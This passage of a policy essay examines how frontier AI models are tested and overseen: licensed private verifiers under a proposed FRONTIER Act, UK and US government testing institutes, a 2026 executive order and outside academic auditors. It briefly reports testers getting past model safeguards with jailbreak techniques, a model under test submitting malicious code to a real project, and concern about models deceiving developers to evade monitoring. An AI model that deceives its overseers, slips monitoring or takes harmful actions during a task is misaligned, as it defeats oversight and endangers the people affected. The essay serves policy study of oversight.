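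How far the power extends depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk rather than a disaster. Read literally, the bill would cover a model that creates a serious risk today, even if no attack was likely for years. Fathom seems to read the power more narrowly, and a court might too. On the narrow reading, a verifier that found bad safeguards but no sign of an approaching attack could not refer the matter to anyone able to order a repair.

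### What happens to a verifier that gets it wrong

Fathom praises the bill for creating verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill holds them accountable mainly through their licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate repairs that the developer had not made.

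This defence gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to report every problem they can think of, because a long list of recommendations protects them and takes little effort to write. However, developers have an interest in hiring a less troublesome verifier next time, which gives verifiers a reason to report less. It is hard to know which pressure would be stronger.

Victims of a catastrophe would have almost no claim against the verifier. The bill makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it has assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed the bill and the department's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A verifier that tested carelessly could therefore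 lose its licence, but it would not have to pay damages for these losses.

One argument for this immunity is that a testing company with 50 staff could not pay for a disaster that cost billions, and without protection the most careful organisations might refuse the work. But with immunity, losing the licence is nearly the only penalty for bad work, so it matters more that the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones.

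### Offering developers protection in court

Other proposals offer developers protection from lawsuits as an incentive to take part. The policy analyst Dean Ball advocates what he calls "private governance", a version of the licensed-verifier idea that he compares to bank supervision. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation and backed a California bill, SB 813. The bill would have had the state attorney general accredit private organisations to set safety standards, and developers that met them would have been protected from tort liability (lawsuits for harm). It failed in the 2026 session.

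Connecticut has gone further than any other state. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study the idea.

| Measure | What it offers the developer | What it demands of the verifier | Status in December 2026 |
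|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | One set of federal rules in place of state rules on the same subjects, with no shield from lawsuits | A federal licence, reports at least every six months, and referral of imminent risks within 72 hours | Proposed |
| California's SB 813 | A shield from tort liability | Accreditation by the attorney general, and standards for developers to meet | Failed |
| Connecticut's pilot | An advantage in court, short of a full shield | Approval by the consumer-protection department | Enacted |

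The FRONTIER Act gives the verifier immunity, but the largest developers must submit to verification, and anyone harmed could still sue them under ordinary state law. SB 813 would have protected the developer instead. A developer that could lose billions in a lawsuit would have had strong reasons both to volunteer and to look for the accredited body with the easiest standards. If that body made a mistake, the people harmed could have lost their claim against the developer.

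Connecticut's compromise seems better on this point. A certificate counts in the company's favour but does not end the case, so the other side can still argue that the verifier did poor work. In effect, a court could then judge the verifier as well as the developer, though only after someone had been harmed. Connecticut will also provide the first real evidence on whether several verifiers can find clients and stay strict, although a state pilot can show little about catastrophic risks from frontier models.

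### Who supports the federal bill

OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, supported the act's audit proposal at a meeting with lawmakers, and that OpenAI had never before supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. This fits the plan OpenAI published in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI wanted to write the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states, barring them from making their own rules in the field. It also wanted a stronger CAISI, the federal body that tests models.

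The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo third-party audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of three states as the target. A large developer could therefore support the bill for its limits on state law as well as for its verifiers, so its support is weak evidence of whether the verifiers would be strict or lenient.

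An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, which would have had CAISI license the verifiers, drew some of the fiercest opposition. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

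Nat Purser, the US policy director of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the draft but called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Purser praised its auditing provisions and narrower preemption but still asked for improvements. Although the bill's preemption covers fewer subjects, it has no end date, whereas the draft's would have ended after three years. If licensed verification worked badly, the states could not try something stricter while the preemption remained in force.

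### Ten years without a catastrophe

A clean record says little about a verifier when the harm is rare, and some simple arithmetic shows how little.

Suppose the clients of a good verifier, taken together, carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a bad one carry a 3% chance. If the risks stay constant and each year is independent, the chances of ten years without a catastrophe are

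0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% for the good verifier and 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% for the bad one.

An official who initially thinks a verifier is equally likely to be good or bad should, after ten clean years, raise the probability that it is good from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.74), or about 55%. To become 95% sure, the official would need to see about 144 clean years in total.

A catastrophe would be more informative, but not conclusive. If one happened in the first year, the official should put the probability that the verifier is bad at 75%, because a catastrophe is three times as likely under a bad verifier. That leaves a one in four chance that the verifier is good and was unlucky. The government would surely revoke the licence anyway, but the harm would already have happened.

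These numbers are invented, and the real problem is probably worse. Verifiers will change their methods and developers will release new models many times in ten years, so a clean record from the first few years is weak evidence about the last few. The difference between a 1% and a 3% annual risk also matters a great deal, because it raises the chance of a catastrophe over ten years from roughly 10% to 26%.

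Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, even if those models have hurt no one. But to find that a verifier had passed an inadequate model, the Under Secretary would need evidence about the model from some other source.

### Other evidence about a verifier

Near misses, in which a model escapes its developer's control but does little damage, are one source of evidence about a verifier's quality, and they should be more common than catastrophes. If they are 20 times as common, the good verifier's clients would have about two in ten years and the bad verifier's about six. If the government treated four or more as the mark of a bad verifier, it would classify either kind correctly about 85% of the time. This is much more reliable than counting catastrophes, but it would still take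 ten years.

The bill would provide some of this information. Developers would have to report the theft of weights, losses of control, and cases where a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that seriously increased the risk. Members of the public could submit reports too, which would help when a company's staff noticed something the company had not reported.

A good verifier will uncover incidents that a bad one misses, so its clients may report more of them. If a high count threatened the licence, verifiers and developers would also share an interest in deciding that a borderline event was not an incident. A fairer measure would be the number of near misses that a verifier should have warned about but did not. The bill's defence for verifiers works this way, since a verifier that reported the weakness beforehand can keep its licence. Bova and colleagues' "vigilant"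 payments, which a regulator forfeits when it misses unsafe behaviour, rest on the same idea. Using near misses would still require somebody to decide, after the event, what the verifier should have noticed.

The government can also review the verifier's methods directly, and the FRONTIER Act relies on this more than on anything else. Review can start on the first day, and an expert can often see that a test is weak before it fails. For example, a verifier that only asks a model plain questions about pathogens will learn little about what a determined attacker could get from it. But a method can look sound in review and still work badly. And if the Under Secretary must approve every element of every plan, verifiers will tend to propose whatever the Under Secretary approved last time, which would reduce the competition between methods that was supposed to be one of the main advantages of private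 verifiers over a single public tester.

The bill provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences, much like the expert group in Hadfield and Clark's example about biological weapons. A panel on biology could bring in people whom the Commerce Department could never hire full-time, but it would still mostly read other people's plans and reports. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but does not expressly require this of panel members. Because the field is small, many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer or a verifier, or will hope to.

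Repeated spot checks are the best of these replies because they produce results when real cases provide too few. Suppose government testers give a verifier 30 models or sets of safeguards with serious weaknesses that the testers know about but don't reveal. If a good verifier misses one in ten and a bad one misses three in ten, they would miss about three and nine. By failing any verifier that missed six or more, the government would classify either kind correctly more than nine times out of ten. It could do this within a year, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

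Such a check measures only how well a verifier finds the kinds of weakness the testers thought to include, so a verifier could do well on all 30 and still miss a new kind of attack. The checks would also have to look enough like ordinary work that the verifier did not make a special effort for them.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time, to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings or to check that a developer had made its repairs. A different verifier could do the new assessment, but the bill does not require this. Two verifiers with the same blind spot would miss the same problems, so a check by the government's own testers would be more convincing. Those testers would need to be good enough to break safeguards that a licensed verifier had passed. The bill provides no money for such a team, and the only fees it lets the Under Secretary collect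 from developers are to cover the cost of registering them.

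## Government testing bodies

A government can test frontier models with its own staff, whether or not it also licenses private verifiers. Britain and the United States have both run such tests since 2024, although neither legally requires developers to submit models for testing.

People who call for government testing often want more than tests. A public body can test models to find out what they can do. It can also set rules, such as which dangerous abilities developers must look for, and legally require developers to get its permission before releasing a model. One body need not do all three. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the rules for drug trials and decides which drugs may go on sale, but drug companies run most of the trials. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but has no power to set rules or block releases.

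An argument for giving government one role may not support giving it others, as with the separate jobs within an audit. For example, government engineers' skill at testing a model for hacking ability is not a reason to let officials decide when the model is released.

### The case made from 2021 to 2023

The early case for state testing was that governments needed better information about AI. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that AI kept surprising governments because they did not measure it. Officials tracked inflation and road traffic continuously but learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was slow. Clark and Hadfield had proposed private regulators less than two years earlier, so Clark evidently saw room for both private regulation and government monitoring.

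The paper proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI systems repeatedly. Governments could pay universities or companies to do parts of the work, but should set the objectives and keep the core data. If they did the central work themselves, they could measure what policymakers needed to know. They would also gain staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments.

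Facial recognition was the paper's main example. The 2018 study *Gender Shades* found that commercial systems worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. The outside researchers had exposed the problem by auditing a few companies once, using a dataset and method that built on NIST's earlier work. NIST then covered much more of the market and could repeat its tests.

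Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to examine products on the market with the access of an ordinary customer, and expressly ruled out privileged access to companies' internal technology. A government that followed their advice could have tested GPT-4 only after its release. They also foresaw that a measurement body might produce information that no policymaker used, so they suggested starting with small projects that a particular department had requested.

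By spring 2023 the debate had moved from measuring AI to controlling it. On 16 May a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, the AI scientist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked each for two or three specific reforms.

Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. The agency would enforce safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape. Altman also wanted independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency, so the state would not be the only judge of whether a model met the rules. The written part of Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) cited ARC's test of GPT-4 as an example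 of outside validation, although OpenAI had controlled the terms of that test.

Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and then said OpenAI would be happy to recommend other people. The exchange was friendly, but it shows how easily a new agency could come to depend on AI companies for its staff.

Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any company released a product to 100 million people. The developer would have to show that the benefits outweighed the harms, and outside scientists would examine its case. A monitoring agency would then watch the product in use and could order its recall.

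Montgomery opposed a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the necessary legal powers. IBM's approach suits a hiring tool, which has a known purpose and an existing body of law, better than a general-purpose model, which can write a joke or help with a cyberattack and has no single regulator covering everything it might do. Senator Mazie Hirono made a similar point, but also struggled to imagine a licensing scheme that could cope with so many uses. Altman answered that the licence was meant for much more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

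In September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. According to Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to manage its risks, test its models before deployment and report harmful incidents. Developers would therefore do the testing, and the body could audit those that applied for a licence. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023.

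*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest academic version of the case. Its 24 authors included Whittlestone, Hadfield and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim. The paper argued that regulators needed safety standards, information about developers' activities, and a way to enforce compliance. An authority could punish violations afterwards, or developers could need a licence to deploy a model and perhaps even to train one. A licence required only for deployment would not cover models that were stolen beforehand or used only within the company.

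Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that tests for dangerous abilities were not yet good enough. They also warned that a regulator without enough expertise would know less than the companies and could be captured by them. On their account, the government had to learn to run tests, or at least to understand them, before it could safely license models.

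### Four claims for public testers

Existing government testing bodies only partly do each of the four things that supporters of state testing expect, which are to answer to the public, take no fee from the developer, use secret knowledge where needed, and act on what they find.

A public agency's staff answer to ministers, and through them to voters, whereas a private auditor answers to its client and perhaps to a licensing office. This matters most for decisions about acceptable risk, which are political. But voters can judge a testing body only if they can see what it does. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, reported that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish only selected results. AISI had a good reason, since a developer that knew the tests could prepare its model for them. But this confidentiality leaves AISI accountable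 mostly to ministers and only weakly to anyone else.

A government tester is financially independent of the developer but not necessarily neutral. It charges no fee, so the developer can't press for leniency by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Under a voluntary agreement, however, the tester needs the developer to provide its next model, and a tester that embarrasses the company may receive that model late or not at all. Governments also want things from AI companies, such as economic growth and military software, and politicians can put pressure on a testing agency through its budget.

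A more distinctive advantage of the state is its access to secret information. To judge whether a model's plan for attacking a power grid would work, a tester may need to know about weaknesses that the grid's operators and the intelligence services keep secret. Whittlestone and Clark expected some security monitoring to rely on classified data for this reason. However, outside experts cannot check a classified test for mistakes. Secret information is also useful mainly for judging risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and much less useful for finding out whether a model deceives its developer.

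Only a state can fine a company or ban its product. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes a legal duty for developers to report their models' capabilities. Without such reports, it warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. But the power to stop a release may make testing harder, because engineers will show an unfinished model more readily to a tester who can only give advice than to one who can delay the launch by months. A legal duty to cooperate would reduce this problem, but engineers would still have reason to volunteer as little as possible.

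The argument about power also supports giving testing bodies more authority than they have had. The British and American institutes cannot fine a developer or stop a release.

### Britain's institute

According to the OECD, AISI began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access to their models. The taskforce wanted to give researchers inside government the resources they would have at those companies, including the computing power to fine-tune models and study their internal workings. If the companies kept their promise, the taskforce's testers could do much more than ARC, which could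 not fine-tune GPT-4.

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" that had surprised everyone, and the institute's mission was to prevent more such surprises. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first task was to set up ways of testing powerful new models, including open-source ones, before their launch. Early testing matters for open-source models because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. In early 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and gave it more work on cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI.

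The government deliberately gave the institute only the first of the three roles. The institute is not a regulator and does not determine government regulation, according to an official description published by the UK Parliament. techUK reported that its results are meant as early warnings, not as certificates that a model is safe. The developer still decides whether to release the model. The institute's research can inform the rules ministers write, but developers can legally ignore its findings.

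By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had started testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before deployment. That spring it agreed with its American counterpart to make their work compatible so that they could share methods and test models together. The first model they tested together before release was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the autumn of 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases, using publicly known techniques. Anthropic released the model in October, and the two institutes published their results the following month. A test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

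These tests are better evidence than the promises of 2023 because they show that rival developers will let a government examine a model before its release. They also show the arrangement's limits, since the testers found that the safeguards were easy to get past, as they were in other models of the time, but it was up to Anthropic to decide whether that justified delaying the release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed problems the institutes had found, which suggests that advice often works, though it probably works best when the fix is easy and the developer already wants to make it.

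Testing also carries risks. AISI says that in July 2026, a model it was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project, though this caused no harm.

### The American institute and the 2025 bill

The American institute opened inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept voluntary agreements as the basis of its work with developers.

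CAISI doesn't always need an agreement to test a model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Whittlestone and Clark had proposed a similar role for a public agency in 2021, measuring products already on the market. Such testing can inform buyers and policymakers, but it happens too late to stop the release of a dangerous model.

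In the same month, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to make government testing compulsory. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, weights and training data on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

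The department would offer classified tests for loss of control, use by hostile states or terrorists, and "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system. Its testers would have to attack models at least as skilfully as real attackers probably would. Independent third parties would also carry out assessments where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

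However, the bill requires developers to submit to testing without making release depend on the result. A developer that had cooperated fully could receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. Testing first may be reasonable, because the sponsors wanted evidence before they decided on permanent rules. The department would have 360 days to recommend such rules, possibly including licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

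Under the bill, the government would do much more testing than under the senators' 2023 framework but have much less power over release. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, the bill would give testers deeper access to the model, but it does not provide for an emergency order if a model turns out to be dangerous. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

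### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities, and the White House began to plan its own testing scheme. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Most of its provisions concern defending government and other computer systems, but one section covers the testing of new models.

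That section gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST's parent department is only consulted, and the section does not mention CAISI. The NSA is a sensible choice for a test of hacking, since few organisations know more about it. But the benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

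A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early to help them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. They are also a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still comply. The order does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly. Officials could ask for repairs or a delay, but the section gives them no new power to require either.

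The administration completed the framework by its deadline in early August but did not publish it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described the tests as voluntary and cited a White House official as saying that talks about the next steps were under way. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) criticised the secrecy within days, and in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not tell which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

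Conner also asked whether developers may still share their models with foreign governments. In September the United States had asked that its own agencies test new models before Britain's AISI does. If developers agree, AISI could have less time before each release, and it has no legal power to demand more. This would be a considerable change, since the two countries' institutes had planned in 2024 to work side by side.

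The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees. They would be well placed to find technical errors, but they depend on the government, often on the same agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be less able to resist an agency that wanted a particular answer.

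The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Publishing them would take little effort and reveal nothing about the secret tests. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and without published criteria, a company that the government turns down cannot know why.

The table compares the roles of the existing bodies with those in the main proposals.

| Body | Tests models | Sets rules | Grants permission to release |
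|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes, by voluntary agreement | No | No |
| CAISI | Yes, by agreement or once a model is public | No binding rules | No |
| NSA, under the 2026 order | Yes, for hacking ability, if the developer takes part | Decides which models are covered | No |
| Agency that Altman proposed in 2023 | Yes, alongside outside auditors | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight body in the 2023 Senate framework | Audits developers, which run their own tests | Through the conditions of the licence | Yes |
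| Energy Department programme in the 2025 bill | Yes, compulsory | Recommends them to Congress | No, but developers must take part before release |

Formally, no existing American body has the third role, whereas the European Commission can now both evaluate models and restrict their sale. Events since June have made many observers doubt that the American system works this way in practice.

### Is it licensing in practice?

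Under the order, nothing in the section on testing authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* read this clause as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", an idea that had been circulating in Washington for weeks. It added that the same section nevertheless laid the groundwork for a compulsory system by providing for a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

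Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and to Fable, its publicly released version. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the effect was broader because the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access.

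On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the request as pressure. The administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

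The argument that this amounts to licensing rests on what the government did, regardless of the name it used. Officials decided which models needed attention, influenced who could use them first, and told a company when it could release one to everybody, as a licensing agency does. A developer that had watched the government take a competitor's model off the market two weeks earlier would also find it hard to treat a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would become an involuntary approval system, and concluded by late June that it had. The foundation and the Center for American Progress come from different political camps, so their agreement carries some weight. Conner's October article adds less support, because Conner also wrote the center's paper.

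The administration's case is that no law requires a developer to join the framework or wait for an answer. Just Security agrees that the order could not have created a lawful permit system, because the president would have needed authority from Congress that the order does not invoke. Courts would quickly block an attempt to enforce one. OpenAI also agreed to the limited launch, and a company may have its own reasons for caution about a model with strong hacking skills. The export controls rested on different powers from the testing framework, so they do not show that the framework is legally compulsory.

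The critics describe June and July more accurately. The developer of GPT-5.6 was ready to release the model, held it back because officials asked, and launched it widely only after they approved. In practice, the developer needed their permission, though not by law. However, this is only one case, and it predates the framework. The case of Fable was different because the government acted against a model that was already on sale. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* called the pattern a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which fits the evidence better than a finished licensing system does.

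Whether the August framework made this practice permanent depends on how the government responds when a developer refuses testing. If a company released a covered model without offering it for testing and the government did nothing, the officially voluntary scheme would also be voluntary in practice. If the Commerce Department responded with export controls, every other developer would treat participation as a condition of release.

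An informal licence also lacks most of the safeguards that make a formal one tolerable. Under a licensing law, a developer could read the standard in advance, expect a decision by a certain date and challenge a refusal in court. The public could find out which models had failed. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but wants Congress to make that power temporary and require disclosure and court review. The FRONTIER Act would meet part of that demand, because its emergency orders have time limits and require written findings.

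## Academic, non-profit and civil-society testers

Some researchers would give much of the testing to people not chosen by the developer or the state. A journalist or an academic can examine a system simply because they suspect a problem. American courts used a score sold by the company Northpointe to predict whether defendants would commit further crimes. The news organisation ProPublica analysed the score in 2016 and found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Northpointe had no contract with ProPublica and no control over the question, the method or the article.

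Raji and colleagues make the fullest academic case for testing by academics, non-profits and civil-society groups. They want public bodies to help these outside testers decide what to investigate, get access to it and publish what they find.

### Help for outside auditors

Raji and colleagues compared thirteen American audit systems, covering areas such as nursing homes, toys, organic food and company accounts. Ten use third parties. Public officials conduct the audits in four of these, and in the other six the audited company chooses and pays an accredited private auditor. All ten give the auditor access to confidential information or premises. Outside examiners of AI systems had no such right, and Raji and colleagues considered this the most serious weakness in AI auditing.

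They make three main proposals:

- A national incident reporting system would let anyone report harm from an algorithm, much as patients and doctors report the side effects of drugs to the FDA. Regulators could look for patterns and offer contracts or rewards to outside auditors who investigate the worst cases.
- An audit oversight board would set standards for auditors and discipline those who broke them. The model is the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee company auditors after the fraud at Enron. An AI board could also make companies change auditors regularly, and forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit.
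- Regulators would arrange access for vetted auditors, who could test a system without the developer revealing everything about it. NIST does something similar in its facial recognition tests, where companies run their models through a special programming interface.

If hundreds of job applicants complained about the same screening tool, the regulator could open an investigation, and the board could supply an accredited auditor, paid from a central fund. The auditor would test the tool through the interface and file a report in a register, with at least a summary open to the public or to vetted readers. Here a public body chooses the tester, so the scheme gives up some of the freedom that made ProPublica's work possible. It keeps more than most proposals do, because Raji and colleagues would let campaign groups, law firms and journalists qualify as auditors. They criticise laws that open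 company data only to academics, who may prefer questions that are new to science over those that matter most to the people affected.

The evidence for incident reporting is fairly good. Complaints about nursing homes, for instance, predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But some affected people complain less than others. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report street problems to city hotlines, and an applicant marked down by a language model may never learn that a model was involved.

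### Why accreditation and not a licence

Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organisation to a state licence. They expect demand for AI audits to grow quickly and cite substantial evidence from other occupations that licensing reduces the supply of services. They also doubt that government will soon have enough skilled staff to do all the inspections itself. Accreditation can also coexist with public oversight, as it does in accounting.

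The evidence that licences improve quality is weak. Several studies found that tightening or loosening the requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality, and stricter licensing of dentists did not improve patients' average results. The evidence for training is stronger. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

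These studies of licensing mostly concern individuals in large professions, so they are only loosely relevant to a law like the FRONTIER Act, which would license a few organisations to examine a handful of developers. A shortage of dentists raises prices for everyone, but the largest AI developers could probably manage with five or ten verifiers. The argument that licensing restricts supply is stronger if the licence also controls who can get access to models, because a university group with one good idea for a test would be unlikely to apply for a federal licence to try it.

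Accreditation could exclude independent researchers, journalists and community groups. The survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?* asked people in the field to rank thirteen possible regulations, and 75 of them put the accreditation of auditors last. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini still recommended considering it, because many auditors worried that their competitors did superficial work, but they warned that it must not lock these groups out.

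### What the auditors reported

For the same study, Costanza-Chock and co-authors listed 438 people from 189 organisations who audited AI systems or did closely related work. They interviewed ten leading figures, then sent a survey to contacts at every organisation and received 152 answers. Of those who answered, 56 had taken part in an audit, 11 of them as third parties.

| Subject | What respondents reported |
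|---|---|
| Disclosure in practice | Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their work, 7 gave some documentation and 4 gave results |
| Disclosure in law | 82% wanted it to be compulsory, but they divided almost evenly between full results and key figures only |
| Access | 50% of third-party and 58% of second-party auditors lacked data or technical access they needed, but no in-house auditor did |
| Effect | 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make |
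| Regulation | 95% wanted compulsory audits, and 1% thought existing rules sufficient |

Auditors in the survey wanted more openness than they practised, and several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. A law requiring disclosure would help, because clients could no longer avoid disclosure by hiring a more discreet auditor. The figure on third-party access rests on at most eleven people, so it is better evidence that the obstacle exists than of how large it is. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and its respondents, most of whom worked in the United States, had audited tools for tasks such as hiring, insurance and credit.

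Fewer than 40% of the auditors checked whether a system could withstand deliberate attack, a central part of testing a frontier model's safeguards. They were skilled mainly at measuring accuracy and bias. If a government had opened frontier models to the auditors of 2022, it would have got many good tests for discrimination but relatively few for misuse.

### The ASPIRE framework

Anderljung and colleagues applied the case for outside scrutiny to frontier language models. Their ASPIRE framework is named after its six requirements: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. The table compares each requirement with the usual position of a researcher working without the developer's invitation.

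| Requirement | What the framework asks for | What an uninvited researcher has |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The deployed system, earlier and related versions of the model, background information, data on its effects, and the ability to fine-tune it | The public product, or the weights if the developer has released them |
| Searching attitude | Creative attempts to find unknown abilities and failures, as well as standard tests | Often a strong one, since nobody imposes a checklist |
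| Proportionality | More scrutiny for more capable, more novel and more widely used models | No means of ensuring it |
| Independence | A developer that gives up some control over the testers, their methods, their access and their results | Nearly complete independence from the developer |
| Resources | Enough time, computing power and pay to attract top experts | Whatever grants allow |
| Expertise | Many disciplines and cultures, with specialists for risks such as biological weapons | Broad knowledge across the field, but little about weapons |

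Anderljung and colleagues want outside testers to have a searching attitude, working more like scientists exploring something new than auditors checking a system against best practice. Outside researchers are well suited to this. Anderljung and colleagues argue for this approach because a developer can prepare for a fixed test, as Volkswagen did when it designed cars to meet emissions limits only during regulators' tests. They suggest having several independent teams attack the same model and paying those that find flaws.

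Their demand for time is much harder to meet. They recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before the release of a frontier model, roughly what GPT-4 received. The American executive order of June 2026 gives even government testers a head start of at most 30 days, and uninvited researchers get no time before release.

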